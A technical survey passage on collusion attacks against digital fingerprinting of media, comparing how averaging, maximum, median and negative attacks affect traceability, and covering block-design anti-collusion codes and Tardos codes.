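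The randomized negative avoids this countermeasure, because its fair coin makes the offsets cancel on average. (A biased coin would leave a mean for the detector to subtract.) But a histogram of the extracted mark now shows two humps, one around $-1.97\sigma$ and one around $+1.97\sigma$. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the detector sort the components into clusters and subtract each cluster's own mean. In the simplest version, all negative components form one cluster and all positive components the other:

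$$w'(j) = \begin{cases} w(j)-\mu_{\text{neg}} & \text{if } w(j)<0\\ w(j)-\mu_{\text{pos}} & \text{if } w(j)>0\end{cases}$$

With 25 colluders, this sorting is almost perfect, and the gap is again about 8. The sorting fails only where all 25 values have the same sign, about once in 17 million components. For distributions with less distinct clusters, Zhao and colleagues suggest fitting a mixture of normal distributions and assigning each component to the nearest cluster.

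The table applies the same arithmetic to the other operations. In one attack, from Hong Zhao's thesis *Multimedia Fingerprinting for Multiuser Forensics and Security* (2004), the coalition outputs a random value between its minimum and maximum.

| Operation, 25 colluders | Mean square of pooled mark, in units of $\sigma^2$ | Gap | Gap after mean removal or clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.04 | 20 | 20 |
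| Median | 0.06 | 16 | 16 |
| Midpoint | 0.13 | 11 | 11 |
| Modified negative | 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Interleaving | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Random value between minimum and maximum | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum or maximum | 4.1 | 2 | 8 |
| Randomized negative | 4.1 | 2 | 8 |

The last column changes which attack a coalition should prefer. Attacks that output extreme values work best against a detector that uses the extracted mark without processing it. Once the detector removes the mean or the clusters, these attacks are easier to trace than interleaving, whose output has neither an offset nor two clusters.

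Interleaving and averaging have similar effects on the expected correlation, but interleaving adds much more noise because it keeps each component at full strength. Zhao's thesis describes the two attacks as similar in their effect on detection, which is true only when some other source of noise is much stronger than the marks.

The number of colluders needed also depends on the operation. To reduce the gap to 4 without adding noise, a coalition that takes the maximum needs about 14 members if the detector doesn't remove the mean and about 55 if it does. Interleaving needs 25 members, and averaging needs 625.

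### What the simulations and image tests found

Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of scoring a recipient:

- The statistic $T_N$ divides the correlation $\langle w, s_i\rangle$ by the length of the recipient's mark.
- The statistic $q$ takes the average of the products $w(j)s_i(j)$ and divides it by its estimated standard error.
- The statistic $Z$ starts from the ordinary correlation coefficient of $w$ and $s_i$ and rescales it so that its standard deviation is about 1.

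A correlation coefficient subtracts the mean of each series before multiplying, so $Z$, unlike the other two statistics, automatically removes the offset from a maximum or minimum attack.

They simulated 100 recipients with normal marks of 10,000 components and variance 1/9, in 2,000 runs, for coalitions of up to about 80. In one comparison they fixed the chance of accusing any innocent recipient at 1% and measured how often the detector caught at least one colluder. In the other they let the detector accuse 1% of the innocents on average and measured the fraction of colluders it caught. The attacks ranked as follows, from most to least effective:

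| Detector | Ranking of attacks |
|---|---|
| $T_N$ or $q$ | minimum = maximum = randomized negative > modified negative > average ≈ median ≈ midpoint |
| $Z$ | randomized negative > modified negative > minimum = maximum > average ≈ median ≈ midpoint |

Both rankings match the arithmetic above, except that the last three attacks come out nearly equal. With 25 colluders, the gap is 11 for the midpoint and 20 for the average, but both gaps are so wide that the detector catches practically everyone, and detection rates hardly differ.

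Under the maximum attack, the rates differ a lot. By the formulas of Zhao and colleagues, a $T_N$ detector that accuses 1% of innocent users catches a little over a third of 25 colluders. If the chance of accusing any innocent user is limited to 1%, it still catches at least one colluder in about three out of four cases. After mean removal, it catches nearly all the colluders under either rule. In the simulations, subtracting the mean or the cluster means greatly improved detection, and the three statistics then performed about equally well under the minimum, maximum and randomized negative attacks.

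The tests on real images used two standard 256 × 256 pixel photographs, Lena and Baboon, which could hold marks of 13,691 and 19,497 components. Zhao and colleagues embedded truncated normal marks in the frequency coefficients, attacked the same coefficients, then subtracted the original and removed any non-zero mean before scoring with $Z$. Even for the largest coalitions, the chance of catching at least one colluder was at least about 88% for Lena and above 99.8% for Baboon. The image tests left out interleaving and the random-value attack, and the modified negative attack was the hardest to trace of those remaining, as the last column of the earlier table would suggest. Baboon did better partly because its mark was longer, and differences in texture may also have helped.

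The minimum, maximum and randomized negative attacks reduce quality more than the other four. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of components that exceed the just-noticeable difference and the squared size of the excess. With untruncated marks, both measures grew with the number of colluders for these three attacks and stayed much lower for the other four. In the example with 25 colluders, the maximum leaves about 4 times the squared distortion of a single marked copy and 100 times that of the average. With truncated marks, both measures are zero for all the attacks.

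### Added noise and the limit on coalition size

A coalition can also add its own noise, which removes most of the reason to prefer one operation over another. According to Zhao's thesis, the attacks perform comparably if they introduce the same total noise power. The formula for the gap gives the same value, 2, for a coalition of 25 that takes the maximum and for one that averages and then adds random noise until the mean square reaches 4.1. However, the detector can subtract the maximum's offset but not random noise that it doesn't know.

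Kiyavash and Moulin (2006), in *A framework for optimizing nonlinear collusion attacks on fingerprinting systems*, analysed coalitions that apply order statistics to Gaussian marks and then add Gaussian noise. The coalition may change its operation from one component to the next or choose it at random, and averaging and the median are special cases. Kiyavash and Moulin proved that all attacks in this class give the same detection performance, and that averaging gives the smallest mean-squared distortion.

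The second result follows from the split into two independent parts, because every other operation adds its own noise to the average. The first result differs from the rankings of Zhao and colleagues because those rankings are for attacks without added noise. All the attacks leave the same expected correlation, and once added noise makes up most of the disturbance, the operation's own contribution hardly matters. If noise as strong as the mark is added in the example with 25 colluders, the gap is 3.9 for both the average and the median, and 3.6 for the maximum after mean removal.

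In *Performance of Random Fingerprinting Codes Under Arbitrary Nonlinear Attacks* (2007), Moulin and Kiyavash extended the analysis to arbitrary non-linear operations and derived how fast the error probability falls as the marks get longer. Later work has therefore used averaging as the benchmark. For example, *On the Vulnerability of Digital Fingerprinting Systems to Finite Alphabet Collusion Attacks* (2016) describes averaging as the optimal order-statistic attack on normal marks under a limit on mean-squared distortion.

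Averaging with added noise is also enough to defeat any marking scheme if the coalition is large enough. Ergun and colleagues proved that $O(\sqrt{N/\ln N})$ colluders suffice, whatever distribution the marks have and whatever detector the distributor uses, provided that distortion means Euclidean distance. Suppose every copy lies within $\Delta/2$ of the original. The coalition averages

$$c = \frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{N}{\ln N}}$$

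copies and adds normal noise with standard deviation $\varepsilon\Delta/(2\sqrt N)$ to each component. Here $\varepsilon$ sets how much quality the coalition gives up, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the attack more effective. The result is almost certainly within about $(1+2\varepsilon^2)\Delta/2$ of the original.

The proof replaces one colluder by an outsider. If the detector identifies a colluder with probability $\rho$, it must accuse some particular member with probability at least $\rho/c$. Now suppose that an innocent recipient takes this member's place in the coalition. Any two copies are at most $\Delta$ apart, so the average moves by at most $\Delta/c$. Normal noise has the same spread in all directions, and only the noise along the line between the two averages can help or hinder the detector. Measured against that noise, the shift is at most

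$$\frac{\Delta/c}{\varepsilon\Delta/(2\sqrt N)} = \frac{2\sqrt N}{\varepsilon c} = \frac{2}{\alpha}\sqrt{\ln N}$$

standard deviations. The two cases look so similar that the detector must sometimes accuse the absent member, who is now innocent. More precisely, a detector that succeeds with probability above about $2/\sqrt{\ln N}$ accuses an innocent recipient with probability at least of order $N^{-k}$, where $k$ depends on $\alpha$.

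For a mark of 10,000 components, $\sqrt{N/\ln N}$ is about 33, which indicates the scale of the number of colluders, not the number itself. With $\alpha = 1$, the shift can be as large as 6 standard deviations, which a detector could easily notice. Reducing the shift to 1.5 standard deviations requires $\alpha = 4$, or about 130 colluders if the noise is as strong as the mark.

Normal marks come close to this limit. In *Resistance of Digital Watermarks to Collusive Attacks*, Kilian, Shamoon and colleagues (1998) showed that a coalition needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{N/\ln n}$ copies to have a realistic chance of erasing normal marks, where $n$ is the number of recipients. The two bounds differ only by a constant factor when $n$ grows no faster than a power of $N$. Ergun and colleagues add that Kilian and colleagues' result requires either a very specialised assumption about the originals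 or a restricted class of attacks, whereas their own attack needs no such assumption.

Liu and colleagues calculated how large a coalition a detector can handle when colluders average their copies, using marks of 10,000 components and noise as strong as the mark. They required the detector to catch a colluder at least 80% of the time and accuse an innocent recipient at most 0.1% of the time. With 10,000 recipients, the detector meets both requirements for coalitions of up to 28 or 29. A pirate who collects 50 copies has a 96% chance of escaping. With only 75 recipients, a detector that accuses just the highest scorer meets both requirements even if all 75 collude, partly because large coalitions leave few innocents to accuse. Wang, Wu and colleagues also concluded in *Anti-collusion forensics of multimedia fingerprinting using orthogonal modulation* (2005) that a few dozen independent copies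 can defeat such a system.

### Attacks outside the embedding domain

The attacks so far act directly on the numbers that carry the mark, but colluders often don't know which numbers those are. Li, Guo and colleagues (2011), in *On Collusion Attack for Digital Fingerprinting*, tested how much this matters. They embedded normally distributed marks of 1,024 components in the cosine-transform coefficients of 256 × 256 images, the kind that JPEG uses. Coalitions then combined the images on the marked coefficients alone, on all cosine coefficients, on pixels, or on the coefficients of a wavelet transform. The researchers also compressed each combined image before detection.

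Averaging gave identical results in all four cases because the transforms are linear. Results for the median, the midpoint and the modified negative varied little between cases. The maximum, minimum and randomized negative were strongest when the coalition worked on the marked coefficients, almost as strong on all cosine coefficients, and clearly weaker on wavelet coefficients or pixels.

Li and colleagues support this pattern with inequalities but don't explain the loss of strength. The split into an average and independent noise offers an explanation. Normally distributed marks stay normally distributed under a linear transform, so taking the maximum of the pixels still amounts to averaging and adding noise. Each colluder's expected correlation in the marked coefficients stays the same, but the amount of noise that reaches those coefficients changes.

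If the mark is about equally strong across the image, taking the maximum of the copies at each pixel raises all pixels by about the same amount. This makes the picture slightly brighter and mainly changes the zero-frequency coefficient, which needn't carry any of the mark. Taking the maximum on pixels therefore removes much of the attack's offset without any correction by the detector.

Second, the remaining noise spreads over all 65,536 coefficients of the image, of which only 1,024 carry the mark. If it spreads evenly, about 1/64 of its power falls on the coefficients the detector uses. This also explains the result for the randomized negative, which has no constant offset to lose. The median and the midpoint add little noise in any domain, so applying them in a different one makes little difference.

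The inequalities also imply that taking the maximum of pixels should be a stronger attack than taking the maximum of wavelet coefficients, but in the experiments the wavelet attack was stronger. This is plausibly because each wavelet coefficient covers a limited range of frequencies, so the noise spreads less far from the marked coefficients than it does when the coalition works on pixels. The same spreading should weaken an attack that takes the maximum of individual network weights if the distributor reads the mark through secret projections of those weights.

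## Short codes built for one combining rule, 2003

Independent marks need a separate noise signal for every recipient, and averaging $c$ copies cuts each signal to $1/c$ of its strength. In *Anti-collusion fingerprinting for multimedia*, Trappe, Wu and colleagues (2003) proposed overlapping marks, so that the part all colluders share survives averaging at full strength. They arranged the overlaps so that this part identifies the whole coalition, up to a fixed size. These anti-collusion codes are far shorter than Boneh and Shaw's, mainly because they only have to withstand averaging.

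### How averaging becomes a logical AND

The distributor first generates $v$ noise-like basis signals $u_1, \dots, u_v$, each covering the whole image. The signals are orthogonal, meaning that any two of them have zero correlation. Recipient $j$ has a codeword of $v$ bits $c_{ij}$, and the mark is

$$w_j = \sum_{i=1}^{v} b_{ij}\,u_i, \qquad b_{ij} = 2c_{ij}-1$$

A 1 in bit $i$ adds the signal $u_i$, and a 0 subtracts it. To read that bit from a leaked copy, the distributor correlates the copy with $u_i$ and compares the result with a threshold.

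When colluders average their copies, they also average their values of $b_{ij}$. Scaled to the strength of a single mark, the reading is 1 where every colluder has a 1, −1 where every colluder has a 0, and in between elsewhere. The largest of these intermediate values is $(c-2)/c$, which occurs when exactly one of the $c$ colluders has a 0. With a threshold between that value and 1, the distributor reads a 1 only where all the colluders have a 1, which gives the logical AND of their codewords. For example, 1110 and 1101 give 1100.

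The gap between the two levels is $2/c$, so larger coalitions make the AND harder to read. Trappe, Wu and Liu concede in a 2002 conference version, *Joint Coding and Embedding for Collusion-Resistant Fingerprinting*, that many 1s and a few 0s may average above the threshold. Karthik and Hatzinakos, in *A novel anti-collusion coding scheme tailored to track linear collusions*, call the AND assumption incorrect for more than two colluders. They are right for a detector that uses only the sign of each reading, since three colluders then produce a majority vote. But a threshold between 1/3 and 1 still gives the AND for three colluders if the noise is low and the distributor knows how strong an undiluted reading should be.

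A code is a $K$-resilient AND anti-collusion code if every group of $K$ or fewer codewords has a different AND from every other such group. The simplest example gives each recipient a codeword with a single 0, in a different position for each recipient. The positions of the 0s in the AND then identify all the colluders, however many there are. But this code needs as many basis signals as there are recipients, which is no better than independent marks.

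### Codewords from block designs

To serve more recipients with fewer signals, the 2003 codes use a structure from combinatorics. A balanced incomplete block design with parameters $(v, k, \lambda)$ is a set of $v$ points and a list of blocks, each containing $k$ of the points, such that every pair of points occurs together in exactly $\lambda$ blocks. Counting pairs gives the number of blocks $n$ and the number of blocks $r$ that contain any given point:

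$$n = \lambda\,\frac{v(v-1)}{k(k-1)}, \qquad r = \lambda\,\frac{v-1}{k-1}$$

Each point stands for a position in the code, and each block stands for a recipient. A recipient's codeword has 0s at the points of their block and 1s everywhere else. The AND of several codewords has 0s exactly on the union of their blocks, so the code works if different groups of blocks always have different unions.

With $\lambda = 1$, this holds for groups of up to $k-1$ blocks. Each pair of points occurs together in only one block, so two blocks share at most one point. Suppose two different groups had the same union. One of them would contain a block $B$ that the other lacks, and the other group would have to cover all $k$ points of $B$. But that group has at most $k-1$ blocks, each covering at most one point of $B$, so at least one point remains uncovered.

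The same argument gives a quick way to trace the colluders. The distributor accuses every recipient whose codeword has a 1 wherever the leaked copy has a 1. Every colluder meets this condition, and no innocent recipient does, because no innocent recipient's block lies inside the union of the colluders' blocks. Unlike Boneh and Shaw's code, this one lets the distributor identify the entire coalition.

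Unique ANDs alone don't guarantee that the quick test works. Cheng and Miao, in *On Anti-Collusion Codes and Detection Algorithms for Multimedia Fingerprinting* (2011), give two codes for seven recipients that differ in a single bit. Both have unique ANDs for up to two colluders, but only one comes from a block design. With the other, the test flags two innocent recipients along with the two colluders. The distributor could still find the right pair by comparing the reading with every possible coalition, but the number of coalitions grows as a power of the number of recipients.

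For a fixed coalition size, the code length $v$ grows roughly as the square root of the number of recipients $n$. A (16, 4, 1) design serves 20 recipients and resists three colluders, and a (112, 4, 1) design serves 1,036. Liu and colleagues estimate that, for about a thousand recipients, Boneh and Shaw's code needs on the order of a million positions and a design-based code on the order of a hundred.

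These lengths don't provide the same protection, since Boneh and Shaw's code would withstand ten colluders instead of three. But the difference in coalition size explains little of the difference in length. A known family of designs from affine geometry includes one with $v = 1{,}331$ and $k = 11$, which serves 16,093 recipients and resists ten colluders. Most of the reduction in length comes from assuming that colluders average their copies and that the distributor can read the result without error.

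The second assumption becomes costly for long codes, because the distributor has to divide a limited amount of mark energy among $v$ signals. For a mark of $N$ components whose power is $R$ times that of the noise, the gap between the levels 1 and $(c-2)/c$, in standard deviations of a reading, is

$$\frac{2}{c}\sqrt{\frac{NR}{v}}$$

With 10,000 components and noise as strong as the mark, this is about 17 for the 16-position code and three colluders, but only 0.5 for the 1,331-position code and ten colluders, which is too low for the distributor to read the AND reliably.

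### The seven-user code

The smallest example in the book by Liu and colleagues is a (7, 3, 1) design, which has seven points and seven blocks of three points each. Every point lies in three blocks, and any two blocks share exactly one point.

| Recipient | Block | Codeword |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 0010111 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 6 | 0101101 |
| 3 | 1, 5, 7 | 0111010 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 5 | 1001011 |
| 5 | 2, 6, 7 | 1011100 |
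| 6 | 3, 4, 7 | 1100110 |
| 7 | 4, 5, 6 | 1110001 |

If recipients 1 and 2 average their copies, the seven readings are −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The threshold turns these into 0000101, and only recipients 1 and 2 have 1s at both position 5 and position 7. Every other pair can be identified the same way, because any two blocks cover five of the seven points and leave two, and each of the 21 pairs of recipients corresponds to a different one of the 21 pairs of positions.

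This code is no shorter than the simplest one, as it uses seven positions for seven recipients, and it fails with three colluders. If recipients 1, 2 and 3 collude, their blocks cover all seven points and the AND is 0000000. Every codeword passes the test, so everyone is a suspect. Cheng and Miao give an equivalent example. If three colluders' blocks instead have no point in common, the AND contains one 1, which narrows the suspects to the colluders and one innocent recipient.

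Now suppose the distributor embeds the seven bits directly, one per component, with a higher value for a 1. A coalition that takes the maximum gets a 1 wherever any member has one, which is the logical OR. With two colluders, the only 0 left is at the point their blocks share. Recipients 1 and 2 produce 0111111, but so do recipients 1 and 3, and recipients 2 and 3, because point 1 lies in all three blocks. The 21 possible pairs produce only seven different words, and three pairs produce each word.

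The distributor can clear the other four recipients but cannot safely accuse any of the remaining three. Boneh and Shaw's argument against fixed binary codes applies here, because 0111111 is the majority word of codewords 1, 2 and 3. In this code, two colluders can produce that word by taking the maximum.

A distributor that keeps using the test designed for the AND accuses nobody, since no codeword has six 1s. Innocent users are still protected, because any pooled word that keeps the 1s shared by all the colluders has at least the 1s of the AND, and extra 1s can only shorten the list of suspects. So for directly embedded bits under the marking assumption, the code prevents framing by up to $k-1$ colluders but doesn't guarantee catching anyone.

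Larger codes have the same weakness, and the median also exposes it. In the (16, 4, 1) code, the median of three directly embedded codewords has 0s only where two of the three blocks meet, which is at most three positions. Every codeword has four 0s, so the test again accuses nobody.

Reversing the bits would make the maximum traceable, but a coalition could take the minimum instead. A distributor could embed each codeword together with its complement, doubling the length. The maximum would then give the OR in the first half and the complement of the AND in the second, while the minimum would give the AND in the first half and the complement of the OR in the second. But the code would still be fixed and binary, so Boneh and Shaw's argument would apply to colluders who mix their bits in other ways.

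### Why a maximum of pixels is not an OR

In the marks of Trappe, Wu and colleagues, each basis signal covers the whole image, so each pixel contains a sum of all $v$ signals with plus or minus signs. A colluder who picks the larger of two pixel values therefore doesn't pick the larger of two code bits. Liu and colleagues argue that this overlap can prevent attackers from changing individual bits at will, and Cheng and Miao adopt the same premise. In the seven-user code, two colluders who subtract their copies get only a sum of four basis signals, which they cannot separate.

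For two colluders, taking the maximum again amounts to averaging and adding uncorrelated noise, as the following identity shows:

$$\max(w_1,w_2) = \frac{w_1+w_2}{2} + \frac{|w_1-w_2|}{2}$$

The first term is the average. If the basis signals are as likely to be positive as negative, reversing all their signs leaves the second term unchanged, so its expected correlation with each basis signal is zero. With basis signals of 10,000 normally distributed components and no other disturbance, recipients 1 and 2 of the seven-user code would still produce readings of about −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, each with a random error of roughly 0.02. Applying the threshold again gives 0000101, whereas directly embedded bits would have given 0111111.

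Stein's lemma similarly shows that, for larger coalitions and normally distributed basis signals, the expected reading is an average of the colluders' bits, weighted by each colluder's probability of holding the largest value. The weights add up to 1, so the expected reading is still 1 wherever all the colluders have a 1. The weights can differ because some marks overlap more than others, and a colluder with a large weight can push a mixed position closer to the threshold.

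Colluders can also deliberately weight their copies unequally. *Statistically secure anti-collusion code design for median attack robustness for practical fingerprinting*, a 2007 paper on extending these codes, describes the original codes as vulnerable to such combinations. If one of two colluders contributes 90% of the pooled copy, a position where that colluder has a 1 and the other has a 0 reads 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector then recovers that colluder's own codeword instead of the AND of the two, and the other colluder escapes detection.

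### Simulations and image tests

The developers tested the codes only under averaging. In their main simulation, three colluders chosen at random from 20 users averaged their marks, which were built from the (16, 4, 1) code. Each mark had 10,000 components, and its power ranged from the noise power down to about 1/300 of it. At 1/100 of the noise power, the gap formula gives only 1.7 standard deviations, so reading errors are common at the weak end of this range.

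A missed 1 leaves innocent recipients under suspicion, while a false 1 eliminates everyone with a 0 at that position, including colluders. Raising the threshold therefore caught more colluders but put more innocent recipients under suspicion. Liu and colleagues also tried a sequential detector, which uses no threshold. It adds suspects one at a time, choosing the recipient who best fits the readings, and stops when another suspect no longer improves the fit. It caught more colluders than the other methods at every noise level and offered the best balance between catching colluders and not suspecting innocent recipients.

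In tests on a 512 × 512 version of the Lena photograph, the copies of recipients 1 and 4 were averaged, and then those of recipients 1, 4 and 8. After JPEG compression at 50% quality, the distributor still recovered the correct AND of the colluders' codewords in both cases, with or without the original image.

Evidence on non-linear attacks comes from related schemes. Seol and Kim, in *Scalable Fingerprinting Scheme using Statistically Secure Anti-Collusion Code*, reused the (16, 4, 1) code for larger populations by dividing recipients into groups. Each recipient's codeword goes into the image blocks assigned to that recipient's group, and random noise fills the other blocks. They list seven attacks, including the minimum, maximum and both negative attacks, but give detailed results only for the average and the median. In their example with six colluders from three groups, the distributor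 identified all six under each of these two and accused nobody else.

Karthik and Hatzinakos also report results for the maximum and minimum, using a different code and embedding. They flip the signs of selected frequency coefficients, so that averaging produces a majority vote, and they designed a 28-position code for 15 recipients around that rule. In a test with four colluders, the distributor identified exactly those four whether they took the average, median, minimum or maximum of the pixels. With six colluders, two more than the code allows for, the distributor caught one under averaging, one under the median, four under the maximum and five under the minimum, without accusing anyone innocent. Each test used a single coalition on one image, but the results support the point that taking the maximum of the pixels needn't defeat a code designed for another rule.

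### Shorter codes that use more of the average

The AND uses only part of the information that averaging reveals. Cheng and Miao added a second threshold just above −1, which shows where at least one colluder has a 1 and so gives the OR. Their smallest example has four recipients with the codewords 110, 101, 011 and 000. When recipient 4 colludes with any one of the others, the AND is 000, but the OR is the other recipient's codeword. Three positions are therefore enough to identify any pair.

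In *On Anti-collusion Codes for Averaging Attack in Multimedia Fingerprinting*, Jiang, Wen and Cheng (2025) also use the exact fractions, so they can serve more recipients with codewords of a given length. In one example, which resists three colluders, five recipients have the codewords 0110, 0100, 0011, 1001 and 0000. If recipients 1, 2 and 3 average their copies, the shares of 1s are 0, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The thirds mean that there are three colluders, and the 0 in the first position rules out recipient 4. The 1 in the last position must then come from recipient 3. Subtracting recipient 3's contribution leaves shares of 0, 1, 1/2 and 0, which identify recipients 1 and 2.

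This method depends even more on the combining rule. If the same three recipients took the maximum of directly embedded bits, they would produce 0111. Recipients 1 and 3 alone, or 2 and 3 alone, could produce the same result. DeepMarks, a system for marking neural networks, later applied the original AND codes to network weights.

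## Random codes and the price of each attack, 2003–2014

Boneh and Shaw's codes withstand every attack but are very long. Anti-collusion codes are short, but they rely on the coalition averaging its copies. Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, constructed codes that also withstand every attack, at roughly the square root of Boneh and Shaw's length. Over the next decade, other researchers shortened the code further and calculated how many positions a distributor needs against each attack. They found that defending against the maximum or the median takes few positions, but only if the distributor knows that the coalition will use that attack.

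### Tardos's algorithm

The distributor follows four steps:

1. For each position $i$, draw a secret number $p_i$ between 0 and 1, called the bias, from the arcsine density $f(p) = \dfrac{1}{\pi\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$.
2. Give each recipient a 1 at position $i$ with probability $p_i$ and a 0 otherwise, independently of everyone else.
3. When a pooled copy turns up, score every recipient at each position where the copy has a 1. Add $\sqrt{(1-p_i)/p_i}$ if the recipient also has a 1, and subtract $\sqrt{p_i/(1-p_i)}$ if the recipient has a 0.
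4. Accuse everyone whose total score exceeds a threshold $Z$.

The arcsine density puts about a fifth of the biases below 0.1 and another fifth above 0.9, so at many positions nearly all recipients have the same symbol. The score gives more weight to rare matches. Sharing a 1 with the pooled copy adds about 10 points at a position with bias 0.01, where few recipients have a 1, but only 0.1 at a position with bias 0.99.

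Etesami and Kiyavash restate Tardos's parameters in *On the Vulnerability of Digital Fingerprinting Systems to Finite Alphabet Collusion Attacks*:

$$m = 100\,c^2\left\lceil \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil, \qquad Z = 20\,c\left\lceil \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the probability of accusing a given innocent recipient. To limit the probability of accusing any innocent recipient among all $n$ to $\varepsilon$, the distributor replaces $\varepsilon$ by $\varepsilon/n$. With ten colluders, a million recipients and a total risk of one in a thousand, the code has 210,000 positions and the threshold is 4,200. Tardos also keeps every bias at least $1/(300c)$ away from 0 and 1. Without these cut-offs, a single match at a position with an extremely small bias could push an innocent recipient over the threshold.

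Up to a constant factor, this length matches the general lower bound of order $c^2$.

### Why the expected score doesn't depend on the attack

An innocent recipient's symbols are independent of the pooled copy once the biases are fixed. At a scored position, the expected contribution is

$$p\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} - (1-p)\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} = 0$$

and the variance is 1. This holds whatever the coalition does.

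For the colluders, suppose that $z$ of the $c$ members have a 1 at some position and the pooled copy has a 1 there too. Their scores at that position add up to $(z-cp)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The coalition knows $z$ but not $p$, so the effect of writing a 1 has to be averaged over all the biases. Weighting by the arcsine density and by the probability of the tally $z$ gives

$$\int_0^1 \frac{z-cp}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\binom{c}{z}p^z(1-p)^{c-z}\,\frac{dp}{\pi\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \;=\; \frac{1}{\pi}\binom{c}{z}\Big[\,p^z(1-p)^{c-z}\Big]_0^1$$

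The bracket is zero at both ends unless $z$ is 0 or $c$. So where the colluders' symbols differ, writing either a 0 or a 1 adds nothing to their expected total score. Where they all have a 1, the marking assumption forces them to write a 1, which adds $1/\pi$. Over $m$ positions, the coalition's expected total is $m/\pi$ and the average colluder's is $m/(\pi c)$, whichever rule the colluders use, including the maximum and the median.

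In the example with 210,000 positions, the average colluder scores about 6,700. An innocent recipient's score has a standard deviation of at most 458, so the threshold of 4,200 is more than nine standard deviations above zero. (The cut-offs change these figures slightly.)

The cancellation works only if the biases stay secret. A coalition that knew them could write a 1 wherever it held fewer 1s than expected and a 0 wherever it held more, which would push its scores below zero.

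### The symmetric score and shorter codes

The attack affects how widely innocent recipients' scores vary, because Tardos scores only the positions where the pooled copy has a 1. It doesn't change the colluders' expected total. If ten colluders write a 1 wherever any of them has a 1, the pooled copy has 1s at 82% of positions, compared with 18% if they write a 0 wherever any of them has a 0. The standard deviation of an innocent recipient's score is more than twice as large in the first case, so taking the maximum is a better attack than taking the minimum if the higher value means 1.

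Škorić, Katzenbeisser and Celik removed this asymmetry by scoring the 0s as well. Laarhoven (2019) gives their scoring rule in *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes*. A recipient's 1 counts for $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a 0 for $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. This amount is added if the recipient's symbol matches the pooled symbol and subtracted if it doesn't. Positions where all the colluders have a 0 now add $1/\pi$ too, so the coalition's expected total doubles to $2m/\pi$. The variance of an innocent recipient's score is $m$ under every attack.

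This gives a quick estimate of the length. The gap between the average colluder and an innocent recipient is $2\sqrt m/(\pi c)$ standard deviations. A normally distributed innocent score exceeds $t$ standard deviations with probability of about $e^{-t^2/2}$, so keeping the total risk to innocent recipients below $\varepsilon$ requires $t = \sqrt{2\ln(n/\varepsilon)}$. Setting the two equal gives

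$$m = \frac{\pi^2}{2}\,c^2\ln\frac{n}{\varepsilon} \approx 4.93\,c^2\ln\frac{n}{\varepsilon}$$

In the running example, this is about 10,200 positions instead of 210,000. The code must be somewhat longer in practice, because at this length the average colluder only just reaches the threshold.

Other researchers shortened the code without changing the score. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, replaced Tardos's arbitrary constants with adjustable parameters and reduced the length by a factor of about 4. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, reached a factor of about 5 by treating the scores as normally distributed and tolerating a higher risk of missing the colluders than of accusing an innocent recipient. By 2010, the shortest code with a full proof was about 5.35% as long as Tardos's, according to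 Nuida's *Short collusion-secure fingerprint codes against three pirates*.

Huang and Moulin, in *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010), and independently Amiri and Tardos, found the best possible constant for the code length. When the coalition size $c$ and the number of recipients $n$ are large, a code that has to withstand every attack needs a length of about $2c^2\ln n$.

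### Order statistics as rules for counting 1s

Attacks on such codes can be compared by the probability $\theta_z$ that the coalition writes a 1 at a position where $z$ of its $c$ members have a 1. The marking assumption fixes $\theta_0 = 0$ and $\theta_c = 1$. The table gives the other values for the numerical operations, assuming that each position has a low and a high physical value. The third column applies if the high value always means 1, and the last column if the distributor secretly flips a coin at each position to decide which value means 1.

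| Numerical operation | Rule on symbols | $\theta_z$ where symbols differ | $\theta_z$ with random polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | All-1 | 1 | ½ |
| Minimum | All-0 | 0 | ½ |
| Median, odd $c$ | Majority vote | 1 if $z > c/2$, otherwise 0 | the same |
| Modified negative, odd $c$ | Minority vote | 1 if $z < c/2$, otherwise 0 | the same |
| Randomized negative | Coin flip | ½ | ½ |
| Interleaving | Interleaving | $z/c$ | $z/c$ |

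The average and the midpoint are missing because they produce values between low and high, and the result depends on how the distributor reads those values. If the distributor rounds to the nearer level, the average becomes a majority vote. Wherever the copies differ, the midpoint is exactly halfway between the two levels, so it becomes a coin flip if the distributor breaks ties at random.

Random polarity affects only the maximum and the minimum, while the median remains a majority vote. Colluders who take the maximum follow the all-1 rule where a high value means 1 and the all-0 rule where it means 0. Averaged over the secret choice of polarity, they write a 1 with probability ½ wherever their symbols differ, regardless of $z$.

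However, the maximum looks like a coin flip only to someone who doesn't know the polarity. The distributor knows it and can sort the positions into those with an all-1 attack and those with an all-0 attack. With the symmetric score and the arcsine density, random polarity makes no difference, because exchanging the two symbols and replacing $p$ by $1-p$ leaves every score unchanged, and $p$ and $1-p$ are equally likely. With Tardos's original score, random polarity prevents the coalition from filling the pooled copy with 1s.

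### What each attack costs the distributor

A simple decoder judges each recipient on that recipient's codeword alone, as Tardos's does. The evidence it can get from one position is the mutual information between a colluder's symbol and the pooled symbol:

$$I(p) = h(a) - p\,h(a_1) - (1-p)\,h(a_0), \qquad h(q) = q\log_2\frac{1}{q} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1}{1-q}$$

Here $a$ is the probability that the pooled copy has a 1, and $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the same probability given that one particular colluder has a 1 or a 0. The function $h(q)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, of a symbol that equals 1 with probability $q$, so $I(p)$ is the average drop in uncertainty about the pooled symbol once the colluder's symbol is known. A distributor who knows the attack in advance does best to use the single bias that maximizes $I(p)$, and this maximum is called the capacity $C$. Identifying one of $n$ recipients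 takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so the code needs at least about $\log_2(n)/C$ positions.

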